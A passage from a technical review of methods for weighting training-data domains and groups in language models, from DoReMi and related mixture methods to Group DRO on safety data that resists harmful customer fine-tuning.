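2. Record each specialist's loss on every example in its own dataset.
3. Train a single generalist on all the datasets. For each example, subtract the specialist's loss from the generalist's and replace any negative result with zero.
4. Average these clipped excess losses within each dataset, and raise the weights of the datasets with the highest averages by the exponential rule.
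5. Update the generalist to lower the same clipped excess losses.

One version applies the weights by reweighting and the other by resampling. The largest experiment trained Zephyr 7B, an open model, on combined datasets for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. In the table, IFEval and AlpacaEval test helpfulness, MBPP and HumanEval test coding, and the ToxiGen score is the percentage of non-toxic output. The average covers all five benchmarks.

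| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | ToxiGen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.30 | 8.64 | 49.90 | 50.46 | 51.60 | 39.18 |
| All data pooled | 38.63 | 11.32 | 50.00 | 54.88 | 99.91 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | 47.50 | 11.78 | 27.70 | 37.80 | 99.99 | 44.96 |
| Specialist references, reweighting | 48.43 | 17.77 | 54.32 | 55.49 | 95.91 | 54.38 |
| Specialist references, resampling | 43.62 | 13.04 | 55.76 | 53.66 | 99.80 | 53.18 |

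Reweighting had the best average, 9.42 points above equal sampling and 3.43 above pooling the data. But it had the worst score of the four trained models on ToxiGen, the only safety test in the table. About 4.1% of its output was toxic, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on pooled data. Resampling kept nearly all of the safety gain. In a separate experiment with only helpfulness and harmlessness data, the better version beat equal sampling by just 0.6 points.

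A model trained with reweighting can be slow to learn from a large safety set when there are many small tasks. Corrado and colleagues combined one safety set of 10,000 examples with ten coding sets of 250 each. Reweighting samples every set equally often, so the model saw only about 1,136 safety examples in one pass, and the share of its outputs that were non-toxic peaked at 90%. With resampling, the model soon saw more safety data, and the share reached almost 100%.

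Training the specialists doubles the number of training updates, regardless of the number of tasks. The specialists do not have to be the best models for their tasks. The resampling version scored 55.76 on MBPP, while the coding specialist scored 52.16. These experiments did not use separate harm categories as groups, so they don't show whether specialist references would help the weakest category.

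### How a reference can reverse the priority

In an invented example, a model has a loss of 1.2 on self-harm and 0.9 on fraud. The developer has a reference model with losses of 1.1 and 0.4 on the same examples, and later trains a second one with a loss of 0.5 on self-harm and the same 0.4 on fraud. The last column shows the weight on self-harm after ten updates with a step size of 1, if the two weights start equal and the losses stay constant.

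| What the update uses | Self-harm | Fraud | Weight on self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 1.2 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Excess loss, first reference | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Excess loss, second reference | 0.7 | 0.5 | 88% |

The model being trained and the examples are the same in every row. Self-harm ranks first by raw loss. Comparison with the first reference model makes most of the self-harm loss look unavoidable, so nearly all the weight goes to fraud. Comparison with the second shows that the loss was avoidable, and self-harm ranks first again.

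A little algebra shows where the error comes from:

measured excess = (model's loss − entropy) − (reference's loss − entropy)

The first bracket is how much the model can still improve, and the second is how far the reference falls short. If the entropy of the self-harm replies were 0.4, the model could still improve by 0.8, but the first reference falls short by 0.7, so the measured excess is only 0.1. On fraud, its shortfall might be close to zero. Any difference in the reference's shortfall between two categories shifts the comparison of their excess losses by the same amount.

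The choice of reference model matters most for the categories that group-robust training should help. Suppose the safety data contain few good examples about self-harm, and the developer trains the reference on those data in their default proportions. The same shortage then weakens both the reference and the model, so their losses on self-harm are similar, the excess loss is small, and the category appears to need no more training. Group DRO on excess loss would give it little weight, while average-loss training would still weight it in proportion to its size.

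Clipping makes the mistake harder to notice. If the model's self-harm loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0, its excess over the first reference is −0.1. Clipping changes this to zero, the same value as for a category where the model has matched an excellent reference. Yet the second reference shows that the model could still improve by at least 0.5. Clipping therefore hides the negative excess, which is evidence that the reference was too weak to serve as a target.

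Excess loss can be negative in practice. In one run, Xia and colleagues cut a 13-billion-parameter model down to 7 billion parameters and then trained it further. Its final loss was 0.08 lower than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's on GitHub, but still 0.11 higher on a large collection of web pages.

There are good reasons to clip, however. Xie, Pham and colleagues clip because their weight update requires non-negative losses. Corrado and colleagues clip to stop the generalist from training past the specialist and overfitting. When they removed clipping from the model's updates, the average score fell from 54.38 to 52.61 with reweighting and from 53.18 to 51.42 with resampling. In both cases the MBPP score dropped to 48.56, below the starting model's score.

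The effect also depends on what the developer clips. Two examples with excess losses of +0.5 and −0.5 have a mean of zero, but clipping each one before averaging gives a mean of 0.25. DoReMi clips each token and AutoMixAlign clips each example, so a category can keep some weight after its mean excess reaches zero. Xia and colleagues clip the mean for a whole domain, which prevents this. In AutoMixAlign, any example with a clipped excess of zero also drops out of the model's update, so a weak specialist can stop the model from learning from that example. A developer who clips can also record the unclipped values to find categories where the model has a lower loss than its reference.

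### Whether better references solve the problem

If a reference model saw too little of one category, one remedy is to train a specialist on each category alone, but a specialist for a small category still has few examples. Its loss on new text may be high, which lowers the excess loss and makes it look as if the model being trained has little left to learn in that category. The specialist may also memorise its training examples and have very low loss on them, so that the category always seems to need more weight. AutoMixAlign uses the specialists' losses on their own training data, so memorisation is the more likely problem there.

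A specialist can also set a target that one model cannot reach while doing its other jobs. The harmlessness specialist in Corrado and colleagues' experiments scored 100% on ToxiGen but only 29.02% on IFEval, compared with 35.30% for the starting model. Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample in which such a target leads to a bad choice. With one small quantity in it set to 0.01, the losses are:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Worst excess |
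|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Excess loss is a model's loss on a group minus the best loss on that group, which is 0 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2. Model A reaches 0 on group 1 but fails completely on group 2. Minimising the worst excess loss selects model B, which is 0.01 better than model C on group 1 and 0.5 worse on group 2. Minimising the worst raw loss selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. Subtracting a reference loss therefore helps when groups differ mainly in how predictable they are, but it can hurt when no single model can reach the reference losses on all groups.

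Training one reference on balanced data avoids this problem, because a single model has to achieve all the reference losses. It also stops the default proportions from determining which categories get a good reference. However, equal shares do not produce equal shortfalls if one category takes more examples to learn than another. The DoReMi experiments give some evidence of this. With a reference trained on equal shares, Xie, Pham and colleagues got a weight of 0.10 for conversations, which rose to 0.22 when they retrained the reference on the new weights.

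A developer could instead fix a target loss for each group before training. Xia and colleagues tried two sets of targets for a 2.7-billion-parameter model that they had cut down from Llama 2 7B. One set was the larger model's own losses. The other was the loss that an ordinary model of the smaller size would be expected to reach in each domain, predicted from curves fitted to Llama 2 models of several sizes. The predicted targets gave slightly better results overall. With them, GitHub's share of the training data was 0.8% instead of 0.4%, and the share of coding problems the model solved within five attempts was 9.2% instead of 5.5%, though its score on school mathematics was slightly lower, at 2.4% instead of 2.7%. Both sets of targets come from existing models, so they reflect whatever those models failed to learn.

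Other methods estimate the minimum during the run, without a reference model. Jiang and colleagues fit a curve to each domain's loss,

predicted loss = ε + β n^(−a)

where n is the number of examples so far and ε is the level at which the curve flattens out. The difference between the current loss and ε is the part that training can still remove. Fitting the curves added less than 0.4% to the training time of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A recent extension by Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also estimates how much text from one domain helps with another. At the same model size, it averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.8% for the earlier method and 42.2% with no data selection. Both methods favour data that they expect to teach the model most, so they do not aim at the worst group,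 but a worst-group method could use their estimates of ε.

These estimates have the same weakness as a poor reference model. A loss curve that levels off at 1.1 looks the same whether the loss has reached the entropy of the text or the model has run out of useful examples. Setting limits on each category's harmful-response rate would remove the need to estimate a minimum loss, but someone would have to choose the limits.

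The most direct way to check a category that looks finished is to train another reference model on more and better examples from that category, then measure its loss on text that neither reference has seen. In the invented example, the self-harm loss would fall from 1.1 to 0.5, showing that the category was not finished. If the loss stayed at 1.1, the developer would have a better reason to move the weight elsewhere, although the new examples might have the same gaps as the old ones.

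## DoReMi and the weighting of pretraining domains

Testing many data mixtures on a full-size language model takes too much compute, so developers need a more efficient way to decide how much web text, code or scientific writing to train on. DoReMi (Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization) uses two small models to find mixture weights for training a large one. Before Xie, Pham and colleagues introduced it in 2023, developers mostly set the weights by intuition or tuned them on test tasks, which could take thousands of training runs.

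### The three stages

The developer first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way on a starting mixture, such as the dataset's default. The developer then trains a small proxy model, used only to find mixture weights, with Group DRO on excess loss. Finally, the developer averages the weights over all of the proxy's training steps and trains the full-size model on data resampled in those proportions.

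In the second stage, the developer draws examples from the k domains with equal probability, whatever the starting mixture was. The weights q start out equal, and each training step has five parts:

1. For every token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's and replace any negative result with zero.
2. Average the results within each domain i to get its clipped excess loss, λᵢ.
3. Multiply each weight qᵢ by exp(ηλᵢ), then divide by the sum of all the weights.
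4. Smooth the weights by replacing each qᵢ with (1 − c)qᵢ + c/k.
5. Update the proxy to reduce its excess loss, weighted by the new q.

Xie and colleagues used η = 1 and c = 0.001 throughout, without much tuning. With 22 domains, the smoothing keeps every weight above about 0.0045%. A domain can recover quickly from this minimum because the weights grow exponentially. If its excess loss were 0.1 higher than that of every other domain, its weight would reach 10% in fewer than 80 steps.

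The average depends on how long the proxy trains. In these experiments, some domains began with very high weights that dropped sharply within the first 50,000 steps, and the weights were fairly stable after that. A shorter run would therefore give those domains a larger share of the final mixture.

In DoReMi, Group DRO trains only the proxy model, which the developer discards, keeping only the averaged domain weights. The large model is trained to minimize average loss on the new mixture, so nothing in the procedure directly controls its loss on the worst domain. The method relies on one fixed mixture being good enough, but Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample shows that this is not always possible when the loss is not convex.

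### The 2023 results

The main experiment used The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Two models with 280 million parameters supplied the weights for one with 8 billion. Each model trained for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens, and the two small ones together needed 8% as much computation as the large one. (*DomainPilot* describes DoReMi as tripling the computation and as tested only on 30 billion tokens, but neither figure fits this experiment.)

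With The Pile's default weights, the 8-billion-parameter model answered an average of 20.0% of questions correctly across five language tasks. DoReMi's weights raised this to 26.6%, a gain of 6.5 points before rounding. With these weights, the model also reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, about 2.6 times faster than the baseline. The table lists the percentage weights of nine domains, including those from a second run with a larger proxy model.

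| Domain | Default | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| PubMed Central | 10.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ArXiv | 10.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
| Books3 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| GitHub | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Training the large model with the domain weights from the 280M proxy lowered its loss on all 22 domains, including those whose share of the data was mostly cut. ArXiv's weight shrank by a factor of 29, yet the loss on it fell from 1.64 to 1.38. The highest loss on any domain fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

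To explain how every domain can gain at once, Xie and colleagues give an example with three domains and a vocabulary of three tokens. One domain always uses the same token, another uses the three with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last uses them equally often. A simple statistical model starts by guessing that all tokens are equally likely, then adjusts its guess as it sees samples. Its expected squared error after n samples is

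(nH + Δ) / (n + 1)²

where H measures how random the domain is and Δ is the error of the starting guess. With ten samples from each domain, the errors are 0.0055, 0.0397 and 0.0551. With 11, 19 and none, they are 0.0046, 0.0224 and 0, so every domain improves. The evenly random domain needs no samples because the starting guess already fits it exactly, and samples would only add noise.

No real domain matches a model's initial predictions so well, but Xie and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in pretraining. A model learns highly predictable text from few examples, and highly random text is already close to the even spread of probability that an untrained model produces. Both kinds of text therefore need less weight, which leaves more for the domains in between, and what the model learns from those may help on other domains.

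### What the excess loss contributes

Xie and colleagues also tested the two terms of the excess loss separately. One version gave more weight to domains where the proxy model's raw loss was high, and the other to domains where the reference model's loss was low. They trained 280-million-parameter models with each set of domain weights.

| Weights based on | Mean loss over domains | Highest domain loss | Domains better than default |
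|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile's default | 2.32 | 2.39 | – |
| Excess loss | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 |
| High proxy loss | 2.62 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Low reference loss | 4.18 | 4.27 | 0 |

Weights based on raw loss increased even the worst domain's loss, from 2.39 to 2.66. This fits the earlier finding by Oren and colleagues that Group DRO without a baseline concentrates on high-entropy text.

Because excess loss depends on the reference model, Xie and colleagues also tried running DoReMi repeatedly, training each new reference model on the weights from the previous round. They used the dataset Google built for its GLaM model and started with equal weights for all domains. Between the first and second rounds, the weight on forums fell from 16% to 4% and the weight on news fell from 10% to 2%. The weights barely changed in the third round.

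The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the first round's weights was only about as accurate as one trained on equal shares of each domain. Training on the second round's weights matched the accuracy of a mixture that earlier researchers had tuned on some of the test tasks. With a 280-million-parameter main model, the second round did slightly worse than the first, so the better mixture depended on model size.

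### How the proxy's size changes the weights

With an 8-billion-parameter main model, DoReMi's gains on The Pile grew as the proxy model went from 70 million to 280 million parameters, but shrank at 1 billion. A larger proxy therefore doesn't always give better weights, even though it is closer in size to the main model.

| Proxy size | Mean loss over domains | Highest domain loss | Mean accuracy (%) |
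|---|---|---|---|
| None (default weights) | 1.64 | 1.71 | 20.03 |
| 70M | 1.53 | 1.63 | 21.11 |
| 150M | 1.52 | 1.56 | 22.51 |
| 280M | 1.40 | 1.46 | 26.56 |
| 1B | 1.54 | 1.58 | 22.35 |

The 6.5-point gain is thus the largest of four, and the other three are between 1.1 and 2.5 points. All four mixtures still lowered the loss on every domain.

The 1B proxy did worse on all 22 domains than its baseline, an ordinary model of the same size, and its mean loss was 2.02 compared with the baseline's 1.87. The 510M and 760M proxies also did worse than their baselines on every domain, and only the 280M proxy beat its baseline on most domains. But a new 1B model trained with the 1B proxy's domain weights had a mean loss of 1.83 and beat the baseline on 19 domains.

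Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because they trained the proxy with reweighting but trained the final model on resampled data. Group DRO can produce useful weights without producing a useful model, which is a risk for anyone who plans to keep the model it trains.

The two proxies also gave very different mixtures. The 280M run put 61% of the weight on Pile-CC, and the 1B run put 33% on OpenWebText2. Xie and colleagues infer that several mixtures may be locally optimal. But both mixtures reduce ArXiv and PubMed Central and raise the combined share of the two web collections, from 24% to 71% in the 280M run and 45% in the 1B run. Some of the benefit may come from these broad shifts, and the exact weights may matter less.

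### Transfer to other models and tokenizers

DoReMi saves computation only if weights from a small model work in a larger one. It would save more if developers could reuse published weights, but Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, found that the published weights did not transfer well. When they trained models with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from The Pile, these weights gave a test perplexity 0.7% worse than the default mixture.

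Xie and colleagues had computed their DoReMi weights using a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Albalak and colleagues used one with about 50,000. With DoReMi weights recomputed for the smaller vocabulary, they got a perplexity 2.6% lower than with the default mixture. The reason is still uncertain, but changing the tokenizer changes the number of tokens in each domain and the loss on each token, and so changes the quantities that DoReMi compares.

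Their own method, Online Data Mixing, avoids the transfer problem by choosing the mixture during the main model's training. It treats the choice of domain as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks among options and sees the reward only for the one picked. The reward for a domain is the training loss on a batch from it, divided by the probability of picking that domain. The method keeps a moving average of each domain's reward, Rᵢ, and sets its probability to

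pᵢ = (1 − kε) × exp(ε′Rᵢ) / Σ exp(ε′Rⱼ) + ε

where ε is a minimum probability that falls during training and ε′ is its value from the previous step. This adds almost no computation and needs no reference or proxy model.

Online Data Mixing reached a final validation perplexity 2.4% lower than the recomputed DoReMi weights and 4.8% lower than the default mixture. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, ranged from 27.5% to 28.4% across the four mixtures, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Online Data Mixing was the best of the four on nine individual domains and the worst on four, including GitHub and both web collections. The recomputed DoReMi weights were best on three domains and worst on only two, roughly what one would hope for from a method that targets the worst excess loss.

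Online Data Mixing's gain may have come largely from evening out the domains rather than from following the losses. With 22 domains, ε is about 0.0012 by the last of the 100,000 steps. If the probabilities are then close to equal, a domain with a loss of 3 gets only about 5% more weight than one with a loss of 1. Albalak and colleagues observed that their mixture was closer to equal shares than the default one, but they did not test equal shares as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from following the losses.

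### Comparison with equal proportions

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, used equal proportions as the main baseline. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a cleaned public dataset with seven sources. No earlier method they tested beat equal proportions on all six. The table gives the average test perplexity (lower is better) for two versions of DoReMi. The reference and proxy models trained for as long as the final model in one version, and for a quarter as long in the other.

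| Sources | Equal proportions | DoReMi, full runs | DoReMi, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | 41.3 | 37.8 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.5 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | 34.7 | 34.9 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 48.5 | 42.7 |
| All seven | 26.4 | 27.1 | 28.8 |

C4 and CommonCrawl are both collections of web pages. DoReMi's three gains with full runs were all below 0.4 points, while its losses reached 6.9 points. Both large losses came from mixtures of GitHub and web text.

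The comparison disadvantages DoReMi in some ways. DoReMi is not designed to minimise average perplexity, and Chen and colleagues set η to 0.01 instead of 1. Their runs were also small, at about 82 million tokens for two or three sources and 655 million for all seven. But DoReMi's large gains on The Pile were over a hand-chosen default mixture. On the GLaM dataset, where the baseline was equal shares, its first round produced no clear gain either.

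Chen and colleagues used eight standard benchmarks to test the models trained on all seven sources, and models with lower perplexity tended to score worse (the correlation between perplexity and score was 0.53). The mixture with the best benchmark results left out three of the seven sources entirely. A method can therefore achieve lower domain loss than other methods and still produce a worse mixture for the model's eventual use.

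### What one domain teaches about another

Chen and colleagues trace the uneven results to how each method predicts the effect of its weights. Over a short stretch of training, they found that the loss on domain i falls by roughly

Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₖpₖ

where pⱼ is domain j's share of the data and Aᵢⱼ is how much training on domain j helps with domain i. To lower the total loss, the developer should favour the domains whose effects add up to the most across all domains. DoReMi raises a domain's weight according to that domain's excess loss alone. This amounts to assuming that Aᵢⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ, so that a domain teaches the model nothing about any other.

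Chen and colleagues measured the actual effects by training from the same checkpoint on many data mixtures. The table shows one result for ArXiv and StackExchange, a question-and-answer dataset. Each number is the predicted fall in loss over 100 steps if one domain made up all the training data.

| | Training on ArXiv | Training on StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ArXiv loss | 0.249 | 0.058 |
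| Fall in StackExchange loss | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| Total | 0.274 | 0.282 |

StackExchange helps slightly more in total than ArXiv because training on it also improves the model somewhat on ArXiv. When the researchers refitted the numbers with the cross-domain effects set to zero, ArXiv was ahead, 0.284 to 0.238, so ignoring those effects would have moved the weights in the wrong direction.

In mixtures of Books and C4, the loss on Books started to rise once the share of Books passed a certain point, so the best mixture for Books contained some web text. This is a problem for any worst-group method that assumes more weight on a group will lower that group's loss. If the worst group's loss falls most when training includes another group's data, raising the worst group's weight can leave too little of that data in the mixture.

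The effects also change during training. GitHub was more useful than C4 after 2,000 steps, but C4 was marginally more useful after 4,000. Because DoReMi uses average weights, it cannot adjust for such a change.

### Estimating the cross-domain effects

DoGE, an earlier method by Fan and colleagues, estimates the effects from gradients. A gradient lists how the loss would change with a small change to each of the model's parameters. If the gradients for two domains point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on one should also lower it on the other. DoGE compares each domain's gradient with the sum of the gradients on validation data from all the domains:

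new pⱼ ∝ pⱼ × exp(η × ∇Lⱼ · Σ ∇Lᵢ)

The dot product is large and positive when a step on domain j would help the domains as a whole. Like DoReMi, DoGE averages the weights from a proxy run and uses them to train the final model, but it needs no reference model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it beat equal proportions on only one of the six combinations, and it did worse than them with 1.4-billion-parameter models. Including cross-domain effects therefore does not help much if the estimates are poor. Gradients predict the effect of only a very small step, and estimates from single batches are noisy, as are the loss measurements that other methods use.

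Chen and colleagues' method, Aioli, measures the effects directly during the main run, which it divides into 20 rounds. At the start of each round, it alternates briefly among several trial mixtures, each weighted toward one domain, and records how the validation loss on every domain changes. It then solves a set of linear equations for Aᵢⱼ and uses the results in the exponential rule to set the mixture for the rest of the round.

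Aioli beat equal proportions on all six combinations, but by an average of only 0.27 perplexity points. When the researchers started with DoReMi's short-run weights and then switched to Aioli, perplexity on all seven sources fell from DoReMi's 28.8 to 26.6, still slightly above the 26.4 for equal proportions. Versions of Aioli that ignored cross-domain effects or measured them only once had higher perplexity on average, but the full method beat both in only three of the six cases.

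The linear formula may be less useful for fine-tuning. It explained about 95% of the variation in loss in the pretraining experiments, but only 42% on average across nine fine-tuning tasks. It worked much better on tasks with open-ended answers than on those with multiple-choice or yes/no answers, which the model seemed to learn quickly and then overfit.

DoGE and Aioli, as tested here, both aim to reduce the average loss. *GRAPE* (2025) returns to the worst-group objective, with separate weights for the sources of training data and the target tasks. It uses group DRO to raise the weights of the tasks that lag behind, then favours the sources that help those tasks most. The experiments cover reasoning tasks and multilingual training. DoReMi, by contrast, uses one set of weights both to identify which domains need help and to choose the training data. Separate weights could also suit a harm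 category with few examples of its own, if examples from a related category helped the model to handle it.

### Changing the mixture during the main run

Xia and colleagues' Sheared LLaMA also uses no proxy model. During training, its dynamic batch loading compares the main model's loss on each domain with a fixed target, then uses the exponential rule to adjust how much data to load from each. Because the weights are computed from the main model itself, they don't have to transfer between model sizes. However, the rule doesn't account for how training on one domain affects the loss on another.

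Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, propose a rule that limits how far the weights can move from equal. They subtract a penalty from the objective that the weights maximise:

Σ qᵢLᵢ − ν × KL(q, equal weights)

The constant ν sets the strength of the penalty. If the losses don't change, the weights settle at values proportional to exp(Lᵢ/ν). In the earlier example with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the weights would settle near 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49 with ν = 1, while the ordinary exponential rule would eventually give nearly all the weight to the third group.

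The second change, called extrapolation, addresses the delay in the weights by moving them a little further in the direction of their latest change before updating the model. Cao and colleagues prove that their algorithm works for a single artificial neuron, even though the neuron's loss is not convex. The proof does not extend to language models.

Cao and colleagues also tried the rule in Sheared LLaMA, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Xia and colleagues had already cut down from Llama 2 7B. After 92.4 million more tokens of training, average accuracy over 11 tasks was 49.87%, compared with 48.91% for dynamic batch loading, which the paper labels DoReMi. About two thirds of the difference came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where accuracy was 63.64% compared with 56.39%. The average gain on the other ten tasks was about 0.3 points. The run was so short that it allowed only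 about 11 measurements of the domain losses, and Cao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

*DomainPilot*, also from 2026, instead changes the mixture once, between two fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-1.7B. It fits a curve to each domain's loss in the first run and gives a larger share to domains that are learning slowly, have a high minimum loss or still have room to improve. Data on using software tools as an agent got 25% more weight, and chat got 8% less. Scores rose from 54.5 to 58.1 on a tool-use test and from 23.2 to 27.0 on a coding test. The curves fitted the losses poorly, explaining 18% to 64% of the variation, and the paper compared the new mixture only with the original, hand-tuned one. Safety was one of the eight training domains, but none of the four benchmarks measured it.

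## Weighting safety data toward the weakest groups

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far of Group DRO inside a safety dataset. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training, and even harmless data can weaken it. Chen and colleagues wanted safety training that survives such fine-tuning, and they looked for the examples whose protection fails first.

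### Finding the examples a model forgets

The method starts by simulating a customer's upload:

1. Train a model on the safety dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Fine-tune it on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples.
3. Check its responses to every prompt in the safety dataset at intervals during the fine-tuning.
4. Put an example in the vulnerable group if its response was safe at the start and harmful at any later check. Put all other examples in the invulnerable group.

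The model forgot roughly twice as many examples when 10% or 20% of the uploaded data was harmful as when none was, but many of the forgotten examples were the same. Uploads for different tasks also made the model forget many of the same examples, so a developer can use a simulated upload in place of one it has never seen. The vulnerable examples were a minority of the dataset, and small shifts in the model's parameters raised the loss on them more than on the other examples.

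The main safety training then draws from the two groups with probabilities q, which start at one half each. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group using the current probabilities, and draw examples from it.
2. Move the parameters temporarily by a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss on those examples fastest, and measure the loss there.
3. Multiply the group's probability by exp(η × loss / q), then divide both probabilities by their sum.
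4. Return to the original parameters and update them to reduce the loss.

The loss in the last two parts is a mixture,

(1 − λ) × loss at the current parameters + λ × loss at the shifted parameters

where λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Part 3 is Group DRO's exponential rule in a form borrowed from bandit algorithms, where dividing by q compensates for seeing some groups' losses less often. The temporary shift imitates the damage that a customer's fine-tuning might do. The method therefore favours the group that would do worst after some damage, which may not be the group with the highest loss now.

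### How much the groups contribute

For the main experiment, Chen, Han and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They then fine-tuned it on one of four tasks, with 10% harmful data each time. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following general instructions (AlpacaEval). After fine-tuning, they gave the model 1,000 unseen harmful instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that a classifier judged harmful. Vaccine, an earlier defence, had the lowest average of the three they compared.

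| Safety training | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Vulnerability-Aware Alignment | 20.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 |

Average accuracy on the four tasks was 56.8%, slightly higher than the 56.2% from ordinary safety training. When the SST-2 upload contained no harmful data, the method also reduced the share of harmful responses from 23.1% to 12.4%. It needed about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. Still, a quarter of responses were harmful after fine-tuning, and on AlpacaEval the improvement was only 3.4 points.

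Several changes to the method, all tested on SST-2, help to separate the effect of the groups from that of the parameter shifts.

| Version | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1 |
| No groups | 26.4 |
| Inverse-frequency sampling | 28.6 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9 |
| Invulnerable group only | 34.0 |

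The version without groups presumably keeps the parameter shifts. If so, the shifts alone produce about half of the 12.9-point improvement over ordinary training, and the grouping produces the other half. Moderate labelling errors cost little. (Swapping examples at random is a mild test, though, because real labelling errors tend to affect particular kinds of example.)

Inverse-frequency sampling did worse than using no groups at all, which is harder to explain, because Idrissi and colleagues found that simple balancing matched Group DRO on three of four tasks. Chen, Han and colleagues expect their sampler to draw evenly from the two groups once the model has learned both equally well, and inverse-frequency sampling normally draws evenly from the start. The 8.6-point gap would then have to come from the order in which the model sees the examples, or partly from chance, since the comparison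 covers only one task. This comparison is the best evidence for adaptive weights on safety data, but it is limited.

Chen, Han and colleagues also used the groups they had found with a Llama model to train Qwen2.5-7B, without rerunning the simulation. After five passes through the customer's data, 22.1% of responses were harmful, compared with 33.1% for ordinary training and 29.5% for the best earlier defence. Vulnerability seems to depend partly on the examples and not only on the model. But they did not do an ungrouped run on Qwen, so the parameter shifts may account for some of the gain.

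### Why forgetting is not a kind of harm

A vulnerable group can include examples of fraud, self-harm and harassment. Suppose a safety dataset has 800 fraud examples and 200 self-harm examples, and the simulation marks 80 of each as vulnerable. Self-harm then makes up half of the vulnerable group and a seventh of the invulnerable one. If the sampler draws evenly from the two groups, self-harm's share of the training data rises from 20% to about 32%, even though the method doesn't use category labels. But the 120 self-harm examples not marked as vulnerable drop from 12% of the data to 7%. If the simulation had marked the same proportion of each category as vulnerable, self-harm's share would not have changed.

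The definition of forgetting also misses examples that were already unsafe. An example counts as forgotten only if its response was safe before the simulated upload and harmful afterward. If the model still responds harmfully to a self-harm prompt after safety training, that example joins the invulnerable group. This should be rare, because the model has just trained on safe responses to the same prompts. But a developer would want to find any category that the first round of training failed to protect, and this grouping would put it with the safest examples.

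The harmful-response rates are averages over all 1,000 test instructions, so one category could have become worse while the average improved. Checking this would be fairly easy because BeaverTails examples have labels for 14 harm categories. A developer could also split each category into vulnerable and invulnerable examples, but with 2,000 examples in 28 groups, the average group would have about 71 examples and the smallest far fewer.

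### Drawing evenly from harm categories

Some evidence suggests that harm categories are meaningful groups inside a model. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separates a model's internal signal for harm in general from the part specific to each category. Adding a category's specific part to the model's internal activity still affected how harmful the model judged a request to be and whether it refused. Safety training on one category may therefore not carry over fully to another. In the Qwen model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, extra safety training added the most protection against harassment, misinformation and general harm, and little or none against other categories.

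The simplest way to use the categories is to fix equal shares before training, as Pham and colleagues do in behaviour-aware sampling. A language model assigns each safety example to one or more harm categories, and the developer draws the same number from each. With 150 examples, equal shares gave the harmfulness score of 1.32 reported earlier, compared with 1.48 for a random draw. On SALAD-Bench, a second test set that includes prompts designed to get past safety training, 23.4% of responses were unsafe with equal shares and 27.4% with a random draw. With 350 examples, the two rates were nearly equal, at 10.7% and 10.5%.

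The choice of examples within each category also matters. In one version, Pham and colleagues picked the examples closest in meaning to the centre of each category. With 100 examples, this gave a lower harmfulness score than drawing equal shares at random (1.52 compared with 1.82), but with 1,000 examples it gave a higher one (0.60 compared with 0.53). Typical examples may teach the basic pattern quickly, while a larger set also needs unusual ones. The shares stay the same throughout training, regardless of how well the model does on each category. Pham and colleagues suggest adapting the selection to the model's behaviour as future work.

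### Separate rewards for each category

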